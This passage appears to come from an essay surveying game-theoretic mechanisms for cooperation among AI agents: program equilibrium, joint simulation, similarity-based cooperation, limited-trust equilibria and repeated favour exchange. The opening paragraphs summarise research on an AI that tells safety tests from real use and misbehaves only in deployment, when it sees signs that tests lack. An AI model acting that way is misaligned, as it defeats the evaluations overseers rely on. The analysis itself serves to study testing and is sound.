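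*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) examines the same problem in a model of safety testing. A company runs an AI on 1,000 tests and, if it never misbehaves, uses it 10,000 times. The AI benefits only from misbehaving in real use. If it can always tell tests from real use, it behaves well in every test, and the company learns nothing from the tests about how it will behave in real use.

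If the AI can never tell tests from real use, it must misbehave at the same rate in both. Its best rate is about 1 in 1,000, which gives it a 37 per cent chance of passing the tests. If it passes, it misbehaves about 10 times in the 10,000 real uses. The tests therefore have a good chance of exposing the AI, and they limit how often it misbehaves even if it passes.

An AI that can only sometimes tell a test from real use is harder to analyse. If real use often contains a sign that could never appear in a test, the AI can misbehave only when it sees that sign and behave well whenever it is unsure. It will then pass every test, however many are run. If instead it is tests that usually contain recognisable signs, the absence of those signs suggests real use. The AI may then misbehave when it is unsure, so a sufficiently realistic test can catch it.

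## What happens when both players can simulate each other?

Alice could simulate Bobble's AI, but the AI could not simulate her. If both players can simulate, each could submit a program that runs the other's program and copies its choice. A player who defected would then face defection, so both would have a reason to cooperate. But if both submit such programs, the first runs the second, which runs the first again, and neither ever returns a choice.

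### A program that sometimes cooperates without looking

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, stops this regress with one extra instruction. His program for the prisoner's dilemma has two steps:

1. With a small probability ε, cooperate without looking at the other program.
2. Otherwise, run the other program against this one and do whatever it does.

Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.1, and each run draws a random number between 0 and 1. The first player's program draws 0.62, so it runs the second player's program. That copy draws 0.35, so it runs a copy of the first program, which draws 0.04 and cooperates. The copy of the second program therefore cooperates, and so does the real first program. The second player's real program runs its own chain of simulations, which may be longer or shorter but also ends in cooperation.

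The probability that a chain is still going after n draws is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. A chain contains 1/ε runs on average. At ε = 0.1, the average is ten runs (the real program and nine simulations), and about one chain in 200 lasts longer than 50 runs.

To see why defecting does not pay, note that in the prisoner's dilemma used here, cooperating gives the other player 3 and defecting gives the player itself 1. Suppose one player submits a different program, which cooperates with probability x. A simulated copy receives the same input as the real program, so it also cooperates with probability x. The partner then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)x, and the player who switched programs expects:

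3[ε + (1 − ε)x] + (1 − x) = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)x

If ε is below 2/3, a program's expected payoff is highest when it always cooperates (x = 1). At ε = 0.1, a program that always defects gets 1.3, while one that always cooperates gets 3. The equilibrium still holds if one player sets ε to zero, because the other player's random draws end the chain of simulations.

The program resembles tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round of a repeated game and then copies the partner's last move. Oesterheld shows how to turn any repeated-game strategy that depends only on the partner's last move into a program of this kind. The resulting program is no easier to exploit than the original strategy.

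### Getting along with other programs

An extra space in the partner's code would make Tennenholtz's program defect, but it doesn't affect a program that responds only to behaviour. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that Oesterheld's program can even cooperate with programs built on a different principle. One such program cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its partner's. Oesterheld's program either cooperates outright or copies its partner, so this is easy to prove and both programs cooperate.

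A more cautious program cooperates only if it can also prove that its partner would probably defect against a player that always defects. Oesterheld's program defects against such a player with probability 1 − ε. If ε is 0.1, that probability is 90 per cent, so a cautious program with a threshold of 95 per cent finds no proof and defects.

Oesterheld's program has the opposite fault. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would give it 4 instead of 3. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Filan objects that some people do write naive programs and that a good program should take advantage of them. Oesterheld replies that a program that looks naive may be part of a strategy. Its author could have chosen at random between submitting that program and submitting one that checks how the partner treats naive programs. Defecting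 is then risky, because the defecting program might be running inside such a check. He accepts that exploiting partners that really are naive would be better, but a program would have to determine whether its partner would still cooperate if it defected, and this is hard to define when the partner can read its code.

Filan also points out that a small ε wastes computation, since the programs call each other many times to reach a predictable result. Oesterheld suggests that a good compiler could recognise the pattern and skip the calls.

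### Why a third player causes trouble

With three players, a program would have to simulate both of the others, and each of those would simulate two more. At ε = 0.1, a program starts 1.8 simulations on average, those start 3.2 more, and those start 5.8 more. The process eventually stops with probability ε/(1 − ε), or one in nine.

A program could run just one of the others, chosen at random. This works in a three-player prisoner's dilemma if ε is at most 1/3, because a player punishes everyone by defecting and doesn't need to know who defected first. But *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* gives a game in which it does need to know:

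- Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives only the defector 8.
- Player 1 can take 3 from player 2 and give it to player 3, do the reverse, or do nothing.

If players 2 and 3 cooperate and player 1 does nothing, everyone gets 6. Player 2 would gain 5 by defecting. Player 3 can take away 3 of this by defecting in return, but player 1 must take another 3 to make the defection unprofitable. If player 1 simulates only player 3 and sees it defect, player 1 can't tell whether player 3 defected first or is punishing player 2. Taking from the wrong player would reward the defector. No program that runs one simulation at a time can sustain the payoffs of 6 each.

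The remedy is to control when the simulations stop. Each program receives a long list of random numbers and counts how many come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts without simulating anything. Otherwise, it runs every program, including its own, on the same list with the first number removed, then with the first two removed, and so on.

With the list 0.62, 0.35, 0.04 and ε = 0.1 again, the program runs every player's program on the list that starts with 0.04, where they all act without looking, and on the list that starts with 0.35, where they have one earlier round to look at. This gives it a history of two rounds, and it can respond to both. Player 1 can therefore see who defected first, and the programs can use grim trigger, which needs a memory of more than one move.

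The number of calls still multiplies at each level, but most repeat earlier ones. With three players, there are only three different simulations per round of the history. If the programs store their results, the average running time is finite and grows no faster than a fixed power of 1/ε. If they don't, the average is infinite for small ε, even though the programs are certain to stop.

### What shared random numbers make possible

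If all the programs receive the same list, they all simulate the same history. The folk theorem then holds for any number of players, even for payoffs that require a lottery.

If each program has its own list of numbers, its simulations show what the others would do with its list, which may differ from what they do with theirs. Punishments that need several players therefore become unreliable. In the paper's example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects can take 14 and leave the cooperators nothing, though at most two pirates can do this, and pirate 1 has first claim. But if two pirates each hire a lawyer, the gold is split fairly and everyone gets 9 after legal fees.

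Suppose pirate 1's program defects with probability 3/4 and bases this choice on a random number that stays the same throughout a simulated history. In any one history, pirate 1 then defects in every round or in none. Each of the other pirates sees a defector with probability 3/4, independently of the other and of what pirate 1 really does. They both hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 averages 10.75. If they punish by defecting instead, pirate 1 averages 10.66. Both figures are above 10, so pirate 1 gains by switching to this program. The paper proves that, without shared random numbers, programs that learn about each other only through simulation cannot sustain 10 for everyone in this game. (The proof excludes programs that punish others by refusing to stop.)

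This problem disappears if every player's payoff is a sum of parts that each depend on only one player's action. It then doesn't matter whether punishments coincide, and the programs can sustain any payoffs that the players could produce by randomising separately, as long as those payoffs are above the punishment level. The prisoner's dilemma and the game with transfers both have payoffs of this form.

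In other games, a simpler arrangement sometimes works better. Suppose player 1 has 3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, who receives double. Player 2 can then keep all 6 or return 4. Programs that simulate each other to a random depth cannot sustain sending and returning, because player 2 could occasionally keep all 6 and would often go undetected. But player 2 could submit a program that returns 4 without simulating anyone, and player 1 could submit one that runs player 2's program with independent random numbers before sending.

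If player 1's program runs player 2's program only once, player 2 can earn an average of 2.25 instead of 2 by submitting a program that is greedy a quarter of the time. If player 1's program runs it twice and sends the money only if both copies return it, any greed lowers player 2's average below 2. Player 1 can commit to this stricter test because its program binds it in advance, whereas Alice could not in the earlier trust game with unpredictable randomness.

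### Watching a simulation together

A shared device could also run the simulations. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes two AI agents who watch a simulation of themselves playing the prisoner's dilemma and then play it for real. A single simulation does not lead them to cooperate, because the simulated agents have no simulation to watch. An agent that has watched one therefore knows it is real and defects.

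The agents in the simulation must therefore be able to watch a simulation too, and so on. Each time the device is due to start another simulation, it does so with probability p, say 0.99, and otherwise makes the agents at that level act immediately. Only the real agents' choices affect anyone's payoff. This game is equivalent to an infinitely repeated one:

1. The deepest simulation finishes first, and its agents have seen nothing, like players in round one. The agents one level up have seen one round, and so on. The real agents choose last.
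2. The game therefore resembles a repeated game that pays only for the last round, when nobody knows which round is last. The real choice comes after exactly t simulated rounds with probability (1 − p)pᵗ.
3. In an infinitely repeated game with discount factor β = p, the round that follows t earlier rounds has exactly this weight in the average payoff. Every pair of strategies earns the same in both games, so the equilibria are the same.

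Reasoning from an agent's point of view gives the same result. However many simulations an agent has seen, the chance that it is real is 1 − p. Suppose both agents use grim trigger. If an agent is real, it gains 1 by defecting. If it is simulated, its defection costs the real agents 2 each, because they will see it and get 1 instead of 3. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if 2p is at least 1 − p, which means p is at least 1/3. This is the same threshold as for β in the repeated game, and it matches the limit of 2/3 on ε in Oesterheld's program.

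The folk theorem carries over, along with its drawbacks. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and one agent can use grim trigger to extort the other, for example by demanding the right to defect whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. Kovarik and colleagues expect the device to help in practice, because players would choose to use it only if they all expected to gain. This seems plausible for mutual defection, which leaves nobody worse off than before. The argument is weaker for extortion, since a player may accept a poor deal that is still better than nothing.

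If the agents know the limit on the number of simulations, cooperation breaks down as it does in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. An agent that has watched the maximum number of simulations knows it isn't being simulated itself, so it defects.

The agents must also be unable to tell simulation from reality. Kovarik and colleagues describe a case in which this is easy to arrange. Alice and Bob each want to give to a charity if the other does, so they authorise a third person, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 for each of them. They give her programs that take a list of earlier donations and return an amount to donate. Cecile runs the nested simulations and pays the amounts chosen by the outermost programs. A program that receives only a list of numbers cannot tell whether it is being simulated. If the agents instead had to pay from their owners' online bank accounts, Cecile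 would need to build a convincing copy of the bank to simulate them.

### Copying in the favour game

Everyone knows the payoffs in these examples. In the favour game, a program that copies refusals has the same problem as grim trigger. Suppose each player submits a program for a single round. If the player's cost is 5, the program refuses. If the cost is 1, the program helps outright with probability ε, and otherwise runs the partner's program with the partner's actual cost and copies its choice.

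As ε approaches 0, favours happen only when both costs are 1. This occurs a quarter of the time and gives each player 3 − 1 = 2, so the average payoff is 0.5. When only one cost is 1, the program with the higher cost refuses because of that cost, and the other program copies the refusal as though it were a defection, so the pair loses a worthwhile favour.

Neither type of player can gain by switching to another program:

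- A player with cost 1 expects ½ × 2 = 1, since its partner's cost is also 1 half the time. If its program refused, it would get nothing.
- A player with cost 5 gets nothing by refusing. If its program helped a partner with cost 1, the partner would help too, but the player would end up with 3 − 5 = −2.

When ε is above 0, this is only an approximate equilibrium, because a player with cost 1 sometimes helps a partner that refuses. That player could gain ε/2 on average by setting its ε to 0, but if both players did so, their programs would never stop.

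The average payoff at a given ε is 0.5 + ε/2. At ε = 1/2, the programs would follow the same rule that gives 0.75 with commitment devices, in which a player helps half the time when only that player has a low cost. The devices can enforce this rule by punishing anyone who submits a different device, but copying cannot enforce it because a partner with cost 5 refuses anyway and so cannot punish a player for not helping.

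One advantage of copying is that nobody needs to prove anything, because a player with cost 1 that told its program the cost was 5 would hardly ever receive a favour.

The players can reach the first best by simulating what the other would do if its cost were 1. When a player's cost is 1, its program could run the partner's program with the partner's cost set to 1, whatever it really is, and copy the result. An honest partner cooperates in this simulation even on a day when it has to refuse in the real game. Each player then helps whenever its cost is 1, and both get an average payoff of 1. A player with cost 1 that cooperated less often would save 1 per favour withheld but lose 1.5(1 − ε) in help from its partner, so this is an equilibrium for any ε up to 1/3.

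This arrangement requires more than copying does. Each real program must receive its player's true cost, since a player with cost 1 could otherwise enter 5 and get 1.5 instead of 0.5. The programs must also have no access to the partner's actual cost. If they did, a player would help only partners whose cost was also 1, and the average would fall back to 0.5.

### When players see only how alike they are

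Players may not be able to run each other's programs. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, each player submits a policy, and each policy receives as input only a number that measures how different the policies are. A mediator might supply this number, or the players might know that their systems share a code base.

The paper's simplest example uses the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as here. Each player chooses a threshold, and its policy cooperates if the difference it observes is no higher than that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player.

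If both players choose a threshold of 1, the gap is zero and both always cooperate. If one player then lowers its threshold by 0.1, the gap rises to 0.1, so this player cooperates with probability 0.8 and its partner with probability 0.9. The player gains 0.2 by defecting more often but loses 0.3 because its partner does too, so it ends up worse off. It is also an equilibrium for both players to choose any other identical threshold between 0 and 1, or for both to choose thresholds at or below 0, in which case they always defect.

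The main theorem states that, with the right measure of difference, players can sustain any outcome in which each gets at least what it could secure under punishment. The measure can be as crude as a single yes or no. In the proof, it returns "no difference" only if both players submitted the assigned policies, and each policy punishes when the measure returns a difference. This is much like comparing program texts, except that whoever computes the measure makes the comparison. The policies therefore need little information about each other, provided that the players can trust the measure.

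A more natural measure allows fewer outcomes, which can help players settle on one. In symmetric games where payoffs add up as they do in the prisoner's dilemma, and under reasonable conditions on the measure, every efficient equilibrium gives both players the same payoff. The kind of extortion that joint simulation allows can therefore no longer be part of an efficient equilibrium.

The paper also tests whether neural networks can learn to cooperate in this way. When two randomly initialised policies took turns learning the best reply to each other, they generally ended up defecting. Policies that were first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random policies reached partly cooperative equilibria.

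In the favour game, the measure would have to compare the players' policies rather than their actions, since two honest players act differently whenever their costs differ. Suppose each policy helps at cost 1 if the observed difference is below its threshold, and the players choose their thresholds before they learn their costs. If both choose 1, they reach the first best. A player that lowered its threshold by 0.1 would save 0.1 on average but lose 0.15. But a player that already knew its cost was 1 would save 0.2 and still lose only 0.15, so it would lower its threshold. To prevent this, the measure would have to count the gap between the thresholds at least twice.

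## Does it pay to trust up to a fixed limit?

Chips, commitment devices and simulation all lead a player to help by making helping its best reply. A player with a trust limit helps even when helping is not its best reply, if the sacrifice is small enough and the others gain more than it loses.

*Limited-trust equilibria* (Murray, Garg and Nagi, 2021) develops this idea for players who meet repeatedly but face a different game each time. Two colleagues may share an office for years without facing exactly the same choice twice, so they can't settle on a way of playing any one game. The definition therefore applies to each game separately. Each player makes small sacrifices for the others and hopes to benefit from theirs in later games.

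### What a player with a trust limit does

Given the other players' strategies, a player with trust limit δ chooses as follows:

1. It works out its selfish best reply and the payoff this would give.
2. It rules out every strategy that would give it more than δ less than that payoff.
3. Among the remaining strategies, it chooses the one with the highest total payoff for all players.

A limited-trust equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which every player does this in response to the strategies the others actually use. The players' limits can differ.

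A player can also randomise. Its own expected payoff and the expected total are both linear in the probabilities it gives to its actions, so choosing those probabilities is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the total by 2, whatever the other does. A player with a limit of 0.5 therefore cooperates with probability 0.5, and two such players get 2 each on average instead of 1.

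Murray and colleagues prove that every game with finitely many players and actions has a limited-trust equilibrium if all the limits are positive. With a limit of zero, a player who was indifferent between two actions would have to choose the one with the higher total payoff, even where an equilibrium required randomising. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem, as Nash's did. Although each player's problem is easy to solve, finding an equilibrium can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, for which no fast general method is known.

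Every limited-trust equilibrium is also an approximate Nash equilibrium, because no player could gain more than its limit by switching strategies. The reverse is not true. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is an exact Nash equilibrium, and so also an approximate one, but players with positive limits would not both defect. They must sacrifice payoff, up to their limits, whenever doing so raises the total payoff. The two concepts coincide only in special cases, such as games with a constant total and equal limits, where no sacrifice can raise the total.

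### Limited trust in the favour game

Murray and colleagues assume that everyone knows the payoffs, but their definition is easy to apply to the favour game. A player with cost 5 refuses at any limit, because the favour would lower the total. If the limit δ is at most 1, a player with cost 1 helps with probability δ, which costs δ on average.

If both players have limit δ, each pays δ/2 per round and receives 3δ/2, so each earns δ. A limit of 0.75 therefore matches the highest average payoff that commitment devices can achieve without payments or proof, and a limit of 1 gives the first best. Nobody has to report a cost, because the player who knows it also decides whether to help. As with promises to pay, this depends on the benefit always being 3.

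The table shows what a player earns per round on average.

| | Partner's limit is δ | Partner's limit is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Own limit is δ | δ | −δ/2 |
| Own limit is 0 | 3δ/2 | 0 |

A player earns δ/2 more with a limit of 0, whatever the partner does. Choosing a limit is therefore also a social dilemma, with the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma.

### Why use a limit instead of a weight?

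An older way to model concern for others is to have each player put a fixed weight on the total payoff. In the version that Murray and colleagues discuss, a player maximises (1 − α) times its own payoff plus α times the total. In the favour game, a player with cost 1 then always helps if α is above 1/3 and never helps if it is below.

If every payoff in the favour game were 100 times as large, the same altruist would still give up 100 to help, but a player with a trust limit of 1 would help only one time in 100. Murray and colleagues see this as an advantage, because someone who would give up €1 so that another person gains €2 may not be willing to give up €100 so that the other gains €200. The drawback is that the limit would prevent 99 per cent of the larger favours, which are just as worthwhile relative to what the helper gives up.

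A player with a weight on the total can also end up giving up a great deal in a large group. Suppose that each unit a player gives up brings 0.1 to each of 1,000 others. The others gain 100 in all, so a player with a weight of just over 1 per cent on the total would give up everything it could, while a player with a trust limit would give up no more than δ.

### How much do players gain in random games?

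Murray and colleagues tested limited trust on randomly generated games in which two players choose simultaneously. They drew each payoff independently, gave both players the same limit, and raised it from 0.01 to 1. They then compared the total payoff with that of the best Nash equilibrium in the same game.

| Distribution of payoffs | Variance | Games | Average gain per player |
|---|---|---|---|
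| Geometric | 12 | 100 with two actions each, 100 with three | About δ |
| Uniform on whole numbers from 0 to 10 | 10 | 100 with two actions each | About 0.65δ |
| Normal | 1 | 100 with two actions each | Rises, then levels off |

An average gain of δ means that for every game in which a player gives up δ, there is another in which it gains 3δ. The gain levels off once the limit is high enough for the players to reach the best total in many of the games. With a variance of 1, payoffs differ so little that a limit well below 1 is high enough. Murray and colleagues expect the other curves to flatten at higher limits too. In the favour game, each player also gains exactly δ until δ reaches 1, after which the gain stops growing.

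These averages exaggerate what limited trust would add in a random game. Murray and colleagues left out every game in which a Nash equilibrium already gave the highest possible total. When a game has several limited-trust equilibria, real players might also end up in a worse one than their program found, because it looked for one at least as good as the best Nash equilibrium and dropped this requirement only after 50 failed attempts.

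Limited trust can lower the total, though this was rare in the simulations. In one example with limits of 0.1, the total falls from 6.2 to about 6.09. The second player's generosity creates a temptation of about 0.13 for the first player, which exceeds the first player's limit of 0.1. The first player therefore sometimes gives in, and the pair loses more from this than it gains from the generosity.

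### When one player moves first

The order of moves matters because a player who moves first can take the other's limit into account. In the following game from the same paper, the first player chooses the row, and the second sees that choice before choosing the column.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 6, 4 | 4, 5 |
| Down | 5, 3 | 8, 1.5 |

Two selfish players choose Down and Left, for a total of 8. If both have a limit of 1 and know it, the first player chooses Up and the second gives up 1 to choose Left, which raises the total to 10.

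With limits of 1.5, the second player would also give up 1.5 to choose Right after Down. The first player can now get 8 from Down and would have to give up 2 to choose Up, which is over its limit. So it chooses Down, and the total is 9.5. The second player gets 1.5, less than the 3 it would get if both were selfish, because the first player exploits the second's greater trust.

Murray and colleagues also simulated 1,000 games of this kind for each of three payoff distributions. With payoffs spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, players who knew each other's limits almost always reached the best total once the limits were about 0.75. When the first player wrongly assumed that the second was selfish, the pair closed only slightly more than 80 per cent of the gap between selfish play and the best total, even with limits of 1. But with exponentially distributed payoffs and limits between about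 0.05 and 0.3, the total was higher when the first player did not know the second's limit, because the first player could not take advantage of that limit.

A limit that others know about can also help the player who has it. In the returned-favour example, the first player has a cost of 1 and the second draws its own cost later. If the second player's limit is δ, the first player expects 1.5δ − 1 from helping, so even a selfish first player helps if δ is at least 2/3. With a limit of 2/3, the second player earns about 2.67 on average, compared with 0 if it were known to be selfish. The second player gains this only if the first has some way of knowing the limit and the second cannot secretly lower it afterwards.

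### Why would a selfish player trust at all?

When both players move simultaneously, the definition doesn't make it rational to have a positive limit. The equilibrium requires players to stay within their limits but takes those limits as given. Murray, Garg and Nagi (2021), who developed the theory, acknowledge in *Limited-Trust in Social Network Games* that limited trust is not self-standing when each game is viewed in isolation. But they argue that players compete for partners and that a selfish player receives fewer invitations.

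In the model, each agent in a social network can invite a fixed number of its neighbours to play in each round, and can accept any number of invitations. The inviting agent moves first in a game with random payoffs. A higher trust limit usually lowers an agent's payoff per game, but it also brings the agent more games because agents prefer partners with higher limits.

The favour game shows how strong this incentive has to be. Suppose a player exchanges favours separately with several partners whose limits are all 1. It earns 1 per round from each partner if its own limit is 1, and 1.5 if its limit is 0. Trust is therefore worthwhile if a limit of 0 would drive away more than a third of its partners.

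Murray and colleagues illustrate the model with seven agents who can each invite two neighbours per round. If all are selfish, one of the agents with four neighbours earns 14.3 per round. If it alone raises its limit to 0.01, all four neighbours invite it every round, and its payoff rises by more than 25 per cent, to 18.0. The other agents together lose almost as much as it gains, since the average payoff across the network barely rises, from 12.012 to 12.014. The payoffs of two agents who lose invitations fall by 11 and 12 per cent.

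If all seven agents have a limit of 2, the average rises by about 14.5 per cent, and every agent's welfare improves. So competition for partners gives each agent a private reason to be slightly more trustworthy than its rivals, and the group benefits when they all act on it.

Murray and colleagues then let agents choose their own limits, up to 30, in a network of friendships from a university karate club. All the agents started out selfish, but competition soon led most of them to move to the maximum and stay there. The average payoff rose by about 21 per cent, whether agents knew each other's limits or had to infer them from past play. In a network of 333 Facebook users, it rose by 22 to 24 per cent. An average game was worth less than 6 to each player, so a limit of 30 would hardly ever stop a player from maximising the total payoff.

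The result depends on how agents choose between equally trustworthy partners. If they choose at random, limits stay high. If they always favour the same ones, the agents passed over drop their limits to 0. Their rivals then no longer need to compete, so limits collapse across the network before agents start competing again. Keeping five agents at the maximum limit prevented most of this cycle.

*Limited-Trust in Diffusion of Competing Alternatives over Social Networks* (Leon, Etesami and Nagi, 2022) applied limited trust to people choosing between two products that work best when neighbours use the same one. In its simulations, selfish people settled on the safer product even when the other was better for everyone. People with limited trust adopted the better product or took longer to settle on the safer one.

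### Too many opportunities, or only one partner

The model predicts that agents are less generous when there are plenty of opportunities. Suppose five agents are each connected only to a sixth agent in the centre. If the central agent can invite at most four of them, they compete for invitations by keeping their limits high. If it can invite all five, every agent's limit falls to 0, because nobody can lose a place by being selfish.

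Two agents who have only each other as partners are also selfish, because neither has to compete for the other's invitation. The two players in the favour game are in this situation, so competition for partners gives them no reason to trust each other unless they can find other partners. Murray and colleagues suggest combining limited trust with strategies such as grim trigger in these cases.

Private information also makes it harder to earn a reputation. In the network model, both players see the payoffs, so each can work out what the other gave up and narrow down the other's limit. In the favour game, a refusal could come from a player with a high limit who faced a cost of 5. Over 100 rounds, a player with a limit of 1 does about 50 favours and one with a limit of 0.8 does about 40, and each count typically varies by about 5. So it takes around 100 rounds to tell them apart with any confidence,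 though a player who never helps stands out much sooner.

The agents also have to keep each new limit long enough for their neighbours to notice it. Otherwise, an agent could earn a good reputation and then exploit its neighbours until they found out. In the simulations where agents learned from past play, they reconsidered their limits about once every 100 rounds.

### How much welfare does temptation buy?

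A plan's exploitability is the most that any one player could gain on average by abandoning it while the others keep to it. If players will tolerate a given level of exploitability, a designer can look for the plan with the highest total payoff at that level, including plans in which a mediator uses a lottery to coordinate the players. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, call these highest totals, taken across all levels, the exploitability-welfare frontier.

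Liu and colleagues prove that the frontier never falls as exploitability rises, and that each further unit of exploitability adds no more welfare than the one before. In their example, a prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 1. With no exploitability, the best total payoff is 0.4, from mutual defection.

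Allowing an exploitability of 0.1 raises the total to 1.0. The mediator tosses a coin to decide which player cooperates while the other defects, so each expects 0.5. A player who always defected would expect 0.6, which is 0.1 more. Reaching the maximum total of 1.2 requires both to cooperate every time, which raises the gain from defecting to 0.4. The first 0.1 of exploitability adds 0.6 to welfare, while the next 0.3 adds only 0.2.

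Two players with trust limits of 0.1 would do less well in this game. The limit lets each cooperate with a probability of about 0.37, for a total payoff of about 0.79. They fall short of the frontier because they randomise separately, with no shared lottery to stop them from both defecting or both cooperating in the same round.

In the favour game, players with trust limits can reach the frontier without a mediator. A player with cost 1 who helps with probability p is tempted to refuse, which would gain them p. If players who know their own costs will tolerate a temptation of up to ε, the highest possible total is 2ε per round, for ε up to 1, and two players with trust limits of ε earn exactly that.

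How much welfare players gain by tolerating some exploitability depends on the game. In some games, an equilibrium already achieves the best total payoff, so tolerating exploitability adds nothing. In others, a tiny tolerance raises the total a great deal. For many large games, it is NP-hard to compute even the starting point of the frontier, which is the best total with no exploitability. Liu and colleagues give a method that is fast if the players' payoffs depend on each other in a sufficiently simple pattern.

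The frontier takes the players' tolerance for temptation as given, just as limited-trust equilibrium takes their limits as given. Neither explains why a selfish player would resist the temptation.

### When do prosocial agents gain individually?

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, argue for building agents that care about the total directly. Each of their prosocial agents maximises its own payoff plus λ times the total. In the favour game, an agent with cost 1 helps if 2λ is at least 1, so the agents reach the first best when λ is at least 1/2. (This is the same threshold as α = 1/3 in the earlier version.)

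They argue that contracts alone can't secure cooperation, because a contract's terms can't depend on differences that there is no way to detect under it. For example, if two firms' AI agents work together on a software project under a contract that requires some work but provides no way to measure effort, both agents may do the minimum.

The formal result assumes that, under every available contract, the best outcome is not a selfish equilibrium in some of the circumstances that the contract must treat alike. Hidden costs alone don't guarantee this. In the favour game, for example, promises to pay for each favour achieve the first best even though no contract can depend on the costs.

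Huang and colleagues also prove that prosocial agents can gain individually in strict social dilemmas such as the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is always better for the individual. If the highest total payoff requires everyone to cooperate, each agent earns more from that outcome than in any equilibrium among selfish agents. They prove separately that an equilibrium with the highest total payoff remains an equilibrium when agents also give weight to the total.

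The result on individual gains follows almost directly from the definition of a social dilemma. It compares a group in which everyone cooperates with one in which everyone defects, so it gives a designer a reason to make all the agents prosocial. It doesn't show that one agent's owner would gain by making that agent prosocial while the others stay the same. In the favour game, each player earns 1 per round if both are prosocial and 0 if neither is, but a prosocial player with a selfish partner loses 0.5.

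Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single selfish agent can make cooperation collapse, and suggest that agents could inspect each other's code for prosociality before working together. With a trust limit, a player can lose at most δ to a selfish partner in any one game, but these losses add up over many games. In the favour game, a player who kept its limit at 1 however its partner behaved would lose about 50 over 100 rounds with a partner who never helped.

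## How should trust change as the relationship unfolds?

A player with a fixed trust limit treats a partner who never helps the same way as one who always does. It could lose less by adjusting its trust to the partner's conduct. But a partner may have an honest reason for refusing to help, and one who knows how trust grows can wait for the best moment to exploit it. How the player should adjust its trust depends on what the players don't know. If they understand each other's motives and only their circumstances vary, they can begin with full trust, but if they doubt each other's lasting motives, they usually do better to start small.

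### Favours that shrink over time

*Trust, Reciprocity, and Favors in Cooperative Relationships* (Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell, 2013) studies a repeated game between two players. In each round, each player has probability p of receiving a dollar, but they never both receive one. Only the player who receives the dollar knows about it, and that player can keep it or send any part of it to the other. Any money sent either grows or disappears. Only the other player sees which, and can therefore always claim to have nothing to send back.

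Suppose money sent grows sixfold half the time and otherwise disappears, so it triples on average. Let p be 1/4, which means nobody has a dollar in half of all rounds, and let β be 0.9. A simple favour exchange works like a single chip. The player who last sent a dollar is the creditor, and the other player is the debtor. The creditor keeps any dollar it receives until the debtor receives a dollar and sends all of it.

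The debtor gives up 1 by sending the dollar, but being the creditor next round is worth 1.82 more than being the debtor, so it sends the dollar even though it could pretend to have received nothing. In general, the exchange works if β is at least β* = 1/(1 + p(m − 1)), where m is the average return on a dollar sent; here β* is 2/3. The players get only half of the possible gain, as with one chip in the favour game.

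A creditor in this exchange has no reason to send anything, since its claim stays the same if it hides a dollar. Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell's improvement is to let the claim shrink after every round in which nobody sends money. Hiding a dollar then costs the creditor part of its claim, so it is willing to send a little. With the numbers above, the players would send these amounts if they received a dollar:

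| Rounds without a transfer since the last favour | Debtor sends | Creditor sends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

The two amounts always add up to 1.15, compared with 1 in the simple exchange, so the players get 57 per cent of the possible gain instead of 50. The improvement is modest because the debtor can also hide a dollar, and it benefits when its debt shrinks. If the debt shrank any faster, the debtor would do better to stall.

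### When both players should suffer for a bad round

The players could instead punish themselves jointly whenever a round passes without a transfer. A player who hides a dollar saves 1, so to deter this, such a round must reduce each player's future payoffs by 1. Honest players also lose this amount whenever nobody has a dollar, which happens with probability 1 − 2p. If they always send their dollars, each gains 2p per round on average from the investments, so the net gain is 2p − (1 − 2p) = 4p − 1.

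The punishment uses up the entire gain when p is 1/4, but the players rarely have to carry it out when p is close to 1/2. The table shows the share of the possible gain under each arrangement at β = 0.9.

| Rounds in which nobody has a dollar | Shrinking favours | Joint punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57% | 0% |
| 30% | 60% | 57% |
| 20% | 62% | 75% |
| 10% | 63% | 89% |

The punishment need not be severe. In the last row, the players could break off for good with a probability of about 14 per cent after each round without a transfer.

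Joint punishment can also work when dollars are scarce but investments rarely fail. The recipient must then send some of the proceeds back at once, and both players suffer if it doesn't. If money sent triples 90 per cent of the time and p is 1/4, joint punishment achieves 85 per cent of the possible gain, compared with 56 per cent for shrinking favours. In both cases, the players do best by punishing the outcome that honest players seldom produce.

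A version of joint punishment works in the favour game, even though ending the relationship after every refusal fails. The players risk ending the relationship only when neither of them helps, so a player who helps is certain to avoid the punishment. At β = 0.9, they must end the relationship with probability 4/9 after a round in which neither helps, and the relationship is worth 5 to each player. This is half of the first best and equals the average with a single chip, but three chips do much better.

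Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell also combine shrinking favours with joint punishment. In the first round, nobody owes anything, so both players can promise to send a whole dollar if they receive one. If one player sends a dollar, that player becomes the creditor and the two continue with shrinking favours. If nobody sends anything, both suffer a punishment. This "honeymoon" helps whenever joint punishment would produce a net gain, which here means p above 1/4.

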